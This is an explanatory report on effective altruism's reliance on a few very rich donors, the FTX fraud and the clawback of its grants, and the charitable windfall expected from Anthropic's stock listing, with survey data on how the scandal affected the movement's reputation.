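# Wealth from AI companies and the lessons of the FTX collapse for trusting rich donors

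## Effective altruism and its dependence on a few large donors

Effective altruism is a movement that began around 2010 and uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its followers pay for malaria nets in poor countries, campaign against factory farming, and work to lower the risk of catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or AI that escapes human control. It started among people who gave away part of an ordinary salary, but within a few years it relied heavily on a few very rich donors. One was Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 amid a huge fraud. Four years later, the stock market listing of the AI company Anthropic made another group with ties to the movement very rich.

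Much of the moral argument for effective altruism comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote in 1972 that distance makes no moral difference. He argued that a person who can cheaply save a stranger abroad has as much reason to act as someone walking past a drowning child. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked together at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell to research charities and recommend the few that do the most good per dollar. Giving What We Can started at Oxford in 2009. Its members promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and it has grown from 23 members to about 11,500.

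Unlike most donors, effective altruists compare causes before they compare charities. They usually ask how many people or animals a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional money would help. For example, Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's largest grantmaker, attributes about a million deaths a year to lead poisoning, similar to the toll of malaria, yet found only $10–15 million a year in philanthropic funding to address lead, less than 1% of what malaria received. Critics object that ranking beneficiaries against one another is elitist, or that the method favours measurable help over political change.

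### Earning to give

The movement's most famous advice is to "earn to give". In *Earning to give*, 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good through their work, describes someone who takes a better-paid job than they otherwise would, in work they believe does no harm, and gives away much of the extra pay, typically 20–50% of their salary.

Jeff Kaufman, formerly a software engineer at Google, is the standard example of earning to give. On a salary of $250,000, Kaufman could give away half. The head of a small charity earned $65,000 at the time, so the gift would have paid almost two such salaries and left Kaufman nearly twice that amount to live on. Over 13 years Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, gave about $2 million, half of it to charities that GiveWell recommends. Kaufman estimated that this half saved 200 lives, at roughly $5,000 each. 80,000 Hours warns against reading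 too much into the salary comparison, since there may be no good charity head available to hire. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to work on detecting pandemics through wastewater, and now expects to do more good that way.

Most people who earn to give resemble Kaufman, but the same reasoning also supports aiming for a much larger fortune. If $125,000 a year does good, $125 million does something like a thousand times as much, at least until the best uses run out, so even a small chance of becoming a billionaire can seem like a sensible career plan. The charity 80,000 Hours accepts that one very rich and committed giver could do more than everyone else who earns to give combined. But it also worries that a fortune tempts its owner to act unethically to protect it, and it now tells anyone aiming that high to find advisers who will object and to set up proper corporate governance. It used to feature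 Bankman-Fried as a model on the page that now carries this advice.

### One Facebook fortune

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and left to start the software company Asana. In 2011 he and Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, set up a foundation called Good Ventures to give away the vast majority of their wealth. Most people advised them to follow their passions. Moskovitz and Tuna write in *Our Story* that this advice did not get them far and that a conversation with Karnofsky helped more. He told them that iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability and that adding iodine to salt easily prevents it. They wondered how many other serious problems could be prevented as easily.

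GiveWell and the couple set up a joint project to find out. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and separated from GiveWell in 2017 as a limited liability company, which let it fund more than registered American charities. It later shortened its name to Open Philanthropy, and since November 2025 it has been called Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, so the researchers who look for grants work at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's communications director writes in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it operated mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

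Large donors soon gave far more than people could give from their salaries. Open Philanthropy made grants of about $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015, and $200–300 million a year by 2017, according to figures collected by 80,000 Hours. In 2025 the organisation directed more than $1 billion, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). At that rate, it directs more in a day than Kaufman and Wise gave in 13 years.

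Donations that GiveWell tracked to its recommended charities grew from $5.2 million in 2011 to $110.1 million in 2015, according to GiveWell. Money from everyone except Good Ventures rose from about $8.1 million in 2013 to $12.7 million in 2014, GiveWell reported, and *GiveWell money moved in 2015* (2016) puts it at almost $40 million in 2015. The couple's giving through Good Ventures grew faster, and by 2015 it made up nearly two thirds of the total. A major donor here means a person or couple whose gifts make up a large share of a field's funding.

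In July 2021, 80,000 Hours estimated that about $46 billion was committed to effective altruism, up from perhaps $10 billion in 2015. The estimate was rough, made mostly off the top of the author's head and without checking with the donors. Some $39 billion of the total, about 85%, belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna or to the founders of FTX. Donors were giving around $420 million a year, about 1% of the committed wealth, and 60% of the giving went through Open Philanthropy.

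The dependence has eased a little since. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a survey of organisations that raise or direct such money, puts the 2025 total at about $2 billion, half of it from Coefficient Giving. By Berger's count, more than $200 million of that half came from donors other than Good Ventures, which leaves the couple behind Good Ventures supplying roughly two fifths of the total. Coefficient Giving has sought other donors since 2024, starting with a $125 million fund against lead poisoning with twelve partners, and it invites anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch.

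Some fields depend on a few large donors more than averages suggest. A charity that distributes malaria nets can also seek money from governments and the public, while an organisation that studies the risks of AI has far fewer potential funders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Coefficient Giving acknowledging that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". (Coefficient Giving is also the primary funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.) GiveWell limits its own dependence by allowing support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures to cover at most 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). The cap does not apply to funding for the charities it recommends, and on 30 November 2026 Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures brought their commitments to those recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 to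 2028. According to Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, they did so partly because they expect much more money from other donors soon and want to save lives now, while it costs less.

### How a founder's shares become a grant

A founder's reported net worth is quite different from money that a charity can spend. An invented example shows the steps between the two.

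Marta starts a software company and owns 10 million of its 100 million shares. An investor pays $20 million for one million shares, which sets a price of $20 a share. The company's valuation, the price of one share times the number of shares, is then $2 billion. Marta's shares are worth $200 million at that price, though nobody has paid her anything. Her $200 million is paper wealth, which is the value of shares or tokens at the latest price, before anyone has sold them.

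Marta publicly pledges to give half of the shares to charity. Like most pledges, this one has no legal force. Charities will read that it is worth $100 million, which is its value at the latest share price.

To keep the promise in cash, Marta needs liquidity, the ability to turn shares into money. Shares in a private company have few buyers, so liquidity usually comes in one of two ways. The company may arrange for staff to sell a limited amount to investors, as Anthropic did in February 2026, or it may list on a stock exchange. Marta's company lists at $20 a share. But a listing normally comes with a lockup, a period in which insiders may not sell their shares, and Marta's lasts six months. When it ends, the price is $8. Marta keeps the pledge in full, but the five million shares bring in $40 million for charity, 40% of the expected sum, or less if selling so many at once pushes the price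 down further.

The $40 million still has to reach someone who can use it. Marta could create a foundation, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, and hire or borrow people to choose the grants. A simpler option is a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that takes a gift now and pays working charities later, on the donor's advice. Marta cannot take the money back, but years may pass before any of it does any good. Eventually the fund pays $2 million to a chain of rural clinics, which spends it on nurses. The chain is a grantee, an organisation or person that receives a grant.

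Then it emerges that Marta's company had been stealing from its customers. Lawyers for the victims can now attempt a clawback, a legal demand that a grantee return money because the donor was insolvent or got it by fraud. The clinics did nothing wrong, but they have already spent the money on nurses' pay. A fall in the share price would not expose them to a clawback. Kaufman made the same point to Transformer about gifts from Anthropic's staff, saying that even if the whole AI industry crashed, nobody could claw back donations from shares the donors had earned legitimately.

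A grantee faces at least three dangers with a donor like Marta: her stake may lose value, she may not give, and the money may turn out to be someone else's. People in the movement saw the first danger. In its 2021 estimate, 80,000 Hours warned that FTX "could easily fall 80% in a market crash", and that owners who tried to sell a large part of such stakes could crash the price themselves. The estimate mostly did not allow for donors losing interest, and it did not mention the possibility of fraud.

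### FTX and Anthropic

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies. Bankman-Fried founded it with the stated goal of earning to give. In 2022 its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, opened a grantmaking programme called the Future Fund, and for some months effective altruism seemed to have a second donor on the scale of Moskovitz and Tuna. FTX went bankrupt that November, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

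Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, out of concern about how the technology was developing. Moskovitz was among the earliest investors. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that he and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its co-founders. Two more of the founders have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, though Transformer notes that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism. The company listed on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its seven co-founders say they will give away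 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), so much of this wealth is still on paper.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once it has happened, makes it easy to overestimate how well a careful observer in 2022 could have foreseen a second fortune. A fair test has to rely on what people wrote at the time and on the base rate, meaning how often something happens in a comparable group before anyone considers the details of one case. The answer also depends on the observer's views about advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Anyone who thought it was near had some reason to expect that the companies building it would become valuable before it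 arrived.

The other question, more urgent for a charity with an offer in hand, is how far to trust a newly rich donor's promise and how much of next year's payroll should depend on it. Moskovitz and Tuna have been making grants for about fifteen years, while Bankman-Fried's Future Fund lasted less than one.

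## The collapse of FTX and what became of its grants

Sam Bankman-Fried came to cryptocurrency through effective altruism. He joined the trading firm Jane Street after graduating from MIT in 2014 and gave about half of his salary there to charity. In the autumn of 2017 he left and worked for a few weeks as director of development at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's community. That November he and Tara Mac Aulay, a colleague from the centre, founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. The billionaire programmer Jaan Tallinn and the investor Luke Ding supplied early money. In its first big trade, Alameda bought bitcoin in the United States and sold it in Japan, where the price was higher, moving up to $25 million a day between the two markets. Several of its early staff soon fell out with Bankman-Fried and left.

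In 2019 Bankman-Fried founded his own exchange, FTX, partly to bring in revenue for Alameda. It became the world's third-largest crypto exchange, with over a million users. Alameda was one of its biggest traders and acted as a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy or sell at any time so that other customers can always trade. Exchanges commonly give market makers some privileges, so a special arrangement for Alameda did not look odd in itself. But Bankman-Fried owned about 90% of Alameda and ran both companies until October 2021, when he made Caroline Ellison and Sam Trabucco joint chief executives of Alameda.

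Sam Bankman-Fried told interviewers that he was getting rich in order to give nearly everything away. In June 2022 he signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth. Estimates put his fortune at about $16 billion shortly before the collapse, nearly all of it in companies he controlled and tokens they had issued.

### The Future Fund

The FTX Foundation opened the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, especially the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, ran the foundation. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, was an unpaid adviser to the fund. The team announced plans to spend at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. In summer 2021, 80,000 Hours had estimated that all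 the movement's donors together were giving less than half of that larger amount each year.

Anyone could apply in an open call that March, and the staff looked for opportunities to make larger grants. In a less usual approach called regranting, the fund also gave more than a hundred people outside the organisation budgets of their own to give away. A biologist who knew a promising student, for example, could recommend a grant for the student's project without having to persuade a committee. The staff checked each recommendation for legal trouble, conflicts of interest and possible harm, and sent the money if they found none. Regranting let a small office fund good projects it might not have known about by relying on people who might. It also spread FTX's money quickly among a large number of recipients, many of them individuals without a lawyer or any reserves.

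The Future Fund said that by 1 September 2022 it had committed about $160 million to 110 nonprofits. These commitments were promises to pay, and the fund had no endowment, so it could pay only as long as FTX and its owner supplied the cash. On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's whole team resigned, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

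### How customers' money reached Alameda

FTX's terms of service forbade it to lend out its customers' deposits. In practice Alameda got at the deposits in two ways.

The simpler way that customer money reached Alameda was through bank deposits. In its early days FTX had no bank account of its own, so customers wired money to an account that Alameda controlled. If a customer wired $10,000 to buy bitcoin, FTX's software credited the customer with $10,000 to trade with, but Alameda had the dollars. Alameda's debt to FTX should have appeared in Alameda's main trading account, but the software recorded it somewhere else, and the dashboard that FTX's managers used did not display it. By the autumn of 2022 the debt had reached about $8 billion.

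Alameda could also take customers' money through FTX's lending system. Ordinary customers could borrow only against collateral, and if their trades went badly enough, the software automatically sold their positions before the losses could fall on other customers. FTX's engineers exempted Alameda from this rule and gave it a credit line that Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, testified was as high as $65 billion. Press reports put all customer assets on the exchange at about $16 billion, so the credit line was effectively unlimited. Alameda could withdraw other customers' coins and keep a negative balance indefinitely.

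Alameda spent the money on investments, property, political donations and repaying its own loans. In the spring and summer of 2022, crypto prices crashed and Alameda's lenders wanted their money back. According to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, FTX then lent Alameda more than half of FTX customers' funds.

Bankman-Fried said at trial that he had asked only for something to stop the software from closing Alameda's positions by mistake. He said he knew that Alameda had borrowed around $2 billion through the credit line, but learned about the $8 billion only in October or November 2022. Other executives conceded that he might not have known exactly how FTX processed its deposits. However, Wang, Ellison and the engineering chief Nishad Singh testified that he had directed them to commit the fraud.

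### The token that covered the gap

FTX's own token, FTT, was a large part of how a shortfall of billions stayed hidden from lenders and auditors. FTX began issuing FTT in 2019. Holders paid lower trading fees, and FTX used part of its revenue to buy tokens back, so FTT behaved a little like a share in the exchange. Alameda held a huge amount of it. So little FTT changed hands on an average day that a few small trades set the price, and Alameda could then apply that price to its entire holding.

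On 2 November 2022 the journalist Ian Allison reported that FTT made up about 40% of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets, or nearly $6 billion. Counted at the market price, the tokens made Alameda look able to repay what it owed, but it could not have sold that many without wrecking the price. The price also depended on people's confidence in FTX, so news of a shortfall at FTX would destroy the value of the tokens that were supposed to cover it. This is an extreme case of paper wealth, because a founder with shares in a real software company at least owns part of a business that earns money from outsiders.

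The Financial Times obtained an FTX balance sheet from just before the bankruptcy. Against about $9 billion of liabilities, it listed $900 million of assets that FTX could sell readily, $5 billion that FTX called less liquid, and $3.2 billion of stakes in private companies. These assets totaled $9.1 billion, so FTX was solvent on paper by only about $100 million. But much of the $5 billion consisted of FTT and another token called Serum, and the columnist Matt Levine pointed out that FTX had made up both.

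### The run

In 2021, FTX bought back a stake held by Binance, its largest rival, and paid partly in FTT. Binance still held 23 million of the tokens, worth about $529 million, when Allison's report came out. A few days later, Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, announced that it would sell them all. Ellison publicly offered to buy them at $22 each. Traders took this as a hint that Alameda had loans that would fail if the price dropped below $22, and they sold.

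Customers withdrew some $6 billion, and FTX could not pay out further withdrawals. On 8 November Zhao agreed in principle to buy the exchange, and FTT lost 80% of its value that day. On 9 November Binance pulled out, citing reports that FTX had mishandled customers' funds. Two days later FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred related companies filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried resigned. That night someone took $473 million out of FTX's accounts without permission. John J. Ray III, who had overseen the liquidation of the energy company Enron, took over and told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

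Bankman-Fried still describes the collapse as "a run on the bank", according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), which cites an interview he gave The Economist in prison that October. A run can ruin an honest bank, because banks openly lend out deposits and cannot call in all the loans at once. But FTX had told its customers that it did not lend their deposits. If that had been true, FTX could have repaid every customer at once and lost only their future business.

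### Conviction, appeal and the request for a pardon

Police in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December 2022, and he agreed to extradition ten days later. He pleaded not guilty. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, jailed him before trial in August 2023 after concluding that he had probably tampered with witnesses. On 2 November 2023 a jury in New York found him guilty on all seven counts, two of wire fraud and five of conspiracy. In March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion, roughly the total that customers, investors and lenders had lost. With credits for good conduct and prison programmes, he may serve around 18 years. Ellison, who had pleaded guilty and testified, received two years, and Wang and Singh avoided prison.

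Bankman-Fried appealed in April 2024. On 12 June 2026, the federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction, sentence and forfeiture, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). Three days earlier, The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026) had reported that the Justice Department's website listed his application for a pardon from President Trump. He had been courting Trump since at least March 2025, when he stressed his donations to Republican causes in an interview from jail.

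Bankman-Fried argued in his appeal, among other things, that FTX could have repaid its customers in full. The judges held that this did not matter given the "robust" evidence of his role in the fraud, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*.

Bankman-Fried took the argument to the Supreme Court on 10 September. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asks whether prosecutors may use evidence of victims' losses in a case about money that the defendant obtained by deceit, and whether a "crushing fine" of $11 billion breaches the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The government's response was due on 16 November 2026, and the court has no deadline for deciding whether to hear the case.

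None of this is likely to affect grant recipients. The bankruptcy is a separate civil case, and a pardon would not reopen its settlements.

### Why grantees had to give money back

A clawback demand comes from the bankruptcy estate, which holds the failed company's remaining assets and must collect as much as it can for the company's creditors. American law allows the estate to undo some payments the company made before it failed.

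One rule covers payments to lenders and other creditors in the 90 days before the filing, to keep any creditor from getting ahead of the others by asking first. Grants fall under a different rule, on fraudulent transfers, which reaches back two years under federal law and often four under state law. The estate can win by showing that the company meant to cheat its creditors. It can also win without proving bad intent if the company was insolvent when it paid and received less than fair value in return.

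A grant nearly always fails the fair-value test, because the donor gets nothing back that it could sell to pay its debts. This also weakens the usual defence, which lets a recipient keep a payment if it accepted the money in good faith and gave something of value in return. A clinic that spends a grant on nurses has acted in good faith and helped its patients, but the donor's creditors have received nothing. Congress protects some charitable gifts from clawback, but only those made by individuals, so a gift from a company such as FTX is not covered.

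The date of a gift therefore strongly affects how easily the estate can recover it. The Future Fund paid out all of its money in the nine months before the bankruptcy, when FTX already had a hole in its accounts. The estate would have had a harder time recovering Alameda's 2018 gifts to effective altruist organisations, because it is much less clear that Alameda was insolvent then.

The largest repayment by a grantee within the movement came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that served as the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other projects. Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that the two charities had together paid the estate $26,786,503, all the money they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. Part of the repayment came from the FTX money itself, and the rest came from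 other donors, who knew what it was for and agreed. Effective Ventures added that people could now give to the projects without worrying that their donations would go to FTX's creditors.

The Charity Commission for England and Wales reports in *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that the British charity returned $4,246,503.16. This is consistent with the announced total, though habryka, a well-known user of the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the two figures conflicted. The Commission oversees only the British charity, and subtracting the British payment from the total leaves about $22.54 million for the American one. The court papers for the American settlement earmark most of the money for the Centre for Effective Altruism and for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and another $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for gifted teenagers.

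According to the regulator's report, the British charity reported itself to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, eight days after the bankruptcy. It still held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money, about as much as it later returned, and the trustees set that money aside. They then asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", a clearance that lets people deal with funds they suspect may be criminal without committing an offence. The regulator opened an inquiry that December and concluded that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly.

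The regulator was more critical of how the charity had been run before then. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to FTX's Future Fund. The inquiry found that it was unclear at times whether they were acting for the charity or for its donor. The charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, and it had no dedicated finance team before 2022. The regulator found no evidence that a conflict had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Both trustees resigned during the inquiry.

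Institutions with no ties to the movement also agreed to return money. In 2023, the Metropolitan Museum of Art agreed to return the full $550,000 that FTX's American arm had given it. Stanford University, where both of Bankman-Fried's parents taught law, promised to return all the gifts it had received from FTX and related companies, which the estate put at about $5.5 million.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and several members of the House of Representatives gave charities sums equal to the FTX donations they had received. But in December 2022 the FTX estate warned recipients that passing the money to a third party, including a charity, would not stop it from demanding repayment. Beto O'Rourke, who was running for governor of Texas, received $1 million in October 2022 and returned it to Bankman-Fried before the election in early November.

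Businesses got better terms than charities. The estate sought $953 million from the exchange Bybit and settled for about $228 million, including Bybit's purchase of tokens from the estate, CoinDesk (2024) reported. It also sought to recover loan repayments from the crypto lender Genesis and settled for $175 million, less than its full claim (Fortune, 2023). Binance has not settled. The estate is suing it, arguing that the 2021 deal in which FTX bought back its own shares was fraudulent, CoinGape reported. In July 2026 a judge narrowed the case but let the estate continue seeking $1.76 billion, according to Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed*.

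Lenders and trading partners can argue that they gave something in return for the money, and they can afford years of litigation. A charity has little basis for that argument and must keep asking the public for donations, which is difficult during a lawsuit over stolen money. Repaying everything was probably cheapest for Effective Ventures, but it could do so only because it still had much of the money and had donors willing to cover the rest.

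Recipients of small grants probably faced less risk in practice than they did legally, because suing a graduate student to recover $20,000 would cost the estate more than it brought in. But in November 2022 they could not know whether the estate would sue anyway, so the sensible response was to stop spending.

### Repayment at 2022 prices

FTX's creditors have since received more than 100% of their approved claims. The court approved a repayment plan in October 2024, when CoinDesk reported that the estate might recover up to $16.3 billion. In July 2026 FTX (2026), which by then existed only to pay its debts, announced a fifth distribution of about $900 million. According to EconoTimes, total payments so far come to 105% of approved claims for larger customers, 103% for lenders and other general creditors, and 120% for "convenience claims", the small claims held by most creditors. The amount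 above 100% is interest for the delay. The estate is still disputing some claims, so some creditors may not have been paid.

The repayment percentages look generous because they are based on what each claim was worth in dollars on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy law converts claims this way so that a court can compare a customer who held bitcoin with a landlord who is owed rent. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, when crypto prices were close to their low, partly because of its collapse. The plan valued a bitcoin at about $16,900, so a customer with one bitcoin on the exchange and a repayment rate of 118% gets about $20,000. That is more than the full claim, but it would have bought less than a third of a bitcoin when the court approved the plan, because the price had risen above $60,000. Holders of FTT received nothing for it, because the court valued the token at zero.

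The estate, meanwhile, kept the coins and company stakes that FTX still owned, and many of them rose in value while the claims stayed fixed, which is largely why full repayment was possible. Many customers objected that they had owned coins, not dollars, and that the gain on their coins had gone to cover FTX's debts. They have a point about fairness, though paying some creditors in coins at 2024 prices would have left less for the others.

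Bankman-Fried has used the repayments to argue that the money was there all along. Even if it had been, he would still be guilty of what the jury convicted him of, which was taking customers' deposits by deceit and putting them at risk. That crime was complete when Alameda spent the money, whatever happened to its investments afterwards. At the sentencing, Kaplan compared him to a thief who takes the loot to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for repaying his victims from the winnings. Customers also had no access to their savings for more than two years, and some sold their claims to investors at a steep discount because they could not wait.

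### The Anthropic shares

The best of those investments was in Anthropic, an AI company. FTX and Alameda put $500 million into it in the spring of 2022, when it was about a year old, for a stake of around 8%. Before the trial ended, Anthropic's value had risen so much that prosecutors asked Kaplan to keep it out of the evidence, arguing that a lucky investment had no bearing on whether the money had been stolen. In his petition to the Supreme Court, Bankman-Fried still objects that the trial court limited his evidence on whether FTX and Alameda had enough assets to repay everyone.

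The estate sold the stake in 2024 at $30 a share. In March it agreed to sell about two thirds of the shares for $884 million. The biggest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company linked to Mubadala, the sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi. Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had learned to trade, also bought shares in that sale. By early June the estate had sold the remaining shares for about $452 million, and the investment firm G Squared was the largest buyer. The two sales brought in roughly $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid two years before.

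The 2024 sale price valued Anthropic at about $17 billion. When the company listed in November 2026, it raised more than four times that amount in a single day, and the gain since the sale belongs to the buyers. Selling was still reasonable at the time, because the estate owed its creditors a fixed number of dollars, which the sale helped to pay, and keeping the shares would have meant risking customers' money on a start-up a second time.

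## What the collapse did to effective altruism's reputation and funding

The damage to effective altruism is harder to measure than the losses of FTX's customers and lenders, which the FTX estate could put in dollars. The movement lost a major donor and some of its standing with outsiders, and many members lost faith in its leaders. Months before the bankruptcy, some members were already worried about how the new money was changing people's behaviour. There are good surveys on reputation and fair figures on funding, but the evidence on conduct is mostly anecdotal.

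### What the public noticed

Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism before November 2022, and most still haven't. Early in 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults, and 12% picked effective altruism from a list as something they had heard of. But some people claim to know terms they don't, and 8% also picked "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. After reading people's own explanations of effective altruism, the researchers estimated that only 1–2% really knew the term.

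The share of Americans who knew of effective altruism (EA) was much the same before and after FTX failed. In a survey of 6,130 adults from before the collapse, 19% claimed to know the term and 2.6% passed the strictest checks of whether they did, according to *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023). In October 2023, after eleven months of headlines about Bankman-Fried, 16% claimed to know it and 1–3% passed, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. A YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans that year had more favorable results. In it, 22% said they were familiar with effective altruism and 81% of those approved of it, though most were probably reacting to the words "effective altruism" rather than to the movement.

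Opinion of effective altruism stayed mostly favourable among the few people who know of it. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), a round-up of the early surveys, reports that about 99% of these people did not mention FTX and that their attitudes had, if anything, improved since before the collapse. By 2025, 65–70% felt positive about the movement and 20–28% felt negative. Those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, against 5.6 among those who had not.

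That gap is based on few people, since 1–2% of the sample is about 55 to 110 respondents. It also doesn't prove that news of FTX turned anyone against effective altruism, because, as the researchers point out, some people may have heard of the movement only through the scandal.

Fewer people also remember the scandal. In 2025, 16% of adults recognised the name FTX, three points fewer than in the summer of 2024, when Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 people. Over the same period, people who read a short description of the movement's ideas came to view them slightly less favourably, especially Republicans, older people and those with less education. FTX is an unlikely cause, since fewer people remembered it.

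Effective altruism recruits heavily at universities, so students' opinions matter more to it than the average adult's. Rethink Priorities surveyed students between November 2022 and February 2023, at the height of the FTX coverage. Most had never come across effective altruism. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what the term meant and where they had first heard it. A reader of the round-up objected that these questions would miss many people whose opinion had dropped, and suggested asking directly about concerns. Still, student group organizers were not very worried either, rating their concern about how their campus saw them at 3.8 out of 10 on average in May 2023. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

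Averages like these could hide damage among the people the movement most wants to reach. *Pulse 2024* suggests that awareness of effective altruism at elite American universities could be over 10%, and the 2023 round-up repeats claims that FTX had unusually spooked people who work in policy. A reader who asked about AI researchers and Bay Area technology workers, who are more likely than most people to know both names, was told that nobody there knew of any plan to survey them.

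### What members thought of their leaders

Inside the movement the reaction was much stronger. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) added questions about FTX to Rethink Priorities' regular survey of members, and 1,312 people answered them. According to Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, not counting those who worked at FTX or Alameda. The crisis had given 58% concerns about the movement's central organisations, such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, and 48% concerns about the leaders of those organisations. Only 25% had new concerns about effective altruism's principles.

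Members mostly still believed in effective altruism's ideas but doubted the people involved. Large majorities still said they tended to trust each of the three organisations, though CEA less than the other two. More members thought the community had responded well so far (47%) than disagreed (21%).

The most engaged members of effective altruism had more concerns about its leaders than other members did. Members who cared most about long-term risks, the field that FTX had funded generously, had fewer concerns of every kind.

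The survey also asked people to score their satisfaction with the community out of 10, both at the time of the survey and as they remembered it from the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points, which the researchers called significant but small and several readers thought was large. Of the 951 people who gave both scores, 43% gave a lower current score and 4% gave a higher one. One reader said that scores like these nearly always land between 7 and 9.5, because unhappy people leave and stop answering surveys, so half a point is a large part of the range people use.

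Memories of past satisfaction can be unreliable, though. A year later, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*, asked 398 members how satisfied they had been just after the collapse. Those who could be matched to their original answers recalled a score of 6.9, but had originally given 7.4. Members also gave the "before" score in the December 2022 survey from memory, and an error of that size would be about as large as the fall in satisfaction calculated from it.

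Satisfaction scores changed less in the regular member survey, which measures only current satisfaction. They averaged 7.26 in 2020, 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024, a decline too small to distinguish from chance. Satisfaction probably did drop after the news, since scores in the 2022 survey fell week by week at every level of engagement. But the drop was probably smaller than the angriest accounts suggest, at least among the people who stayed.

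In the follow-up survey, which ran from December 2023 to January 2024, members trusted CEA and Open Philanthropy slightly less than they had a year earlier. The survey found that 46% wanted the community to change further because of FTX, and 41% agreed that the community had "a vacuum of leadership", though David Moss, who co-wrote the report, gave that last result little weight because the question was leading. By then FTX was one complaint among several. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% named FTX as very important, while 22% named the way the movement chose its causes. Other scandals had followed during 2023, including cases of sexual harassment.

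The leaders' behavior after the bankruptcy may have mattered as much as any link to Bankman-Fried. One member complained in June 2023 that various leaders had gone quiet, citing legal reasons, and that no major changes had followed. But the regulator's inquiry into CEA's parent charity was still open that month, and lawyers tell clients in that position to say little.

When asked directly, nearly a third of effective altruism's members said they had lost substantial trust in its leaders after FTX collapsed. In answer to an open question, about one in eighteen students who knew of the movement mentioned FTX. These figures are not directly comparable, because people usually report more unhappiness when asked directly. Even so, early surveys found hardly any change of opinion outside the movement.

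### The money that went, and why

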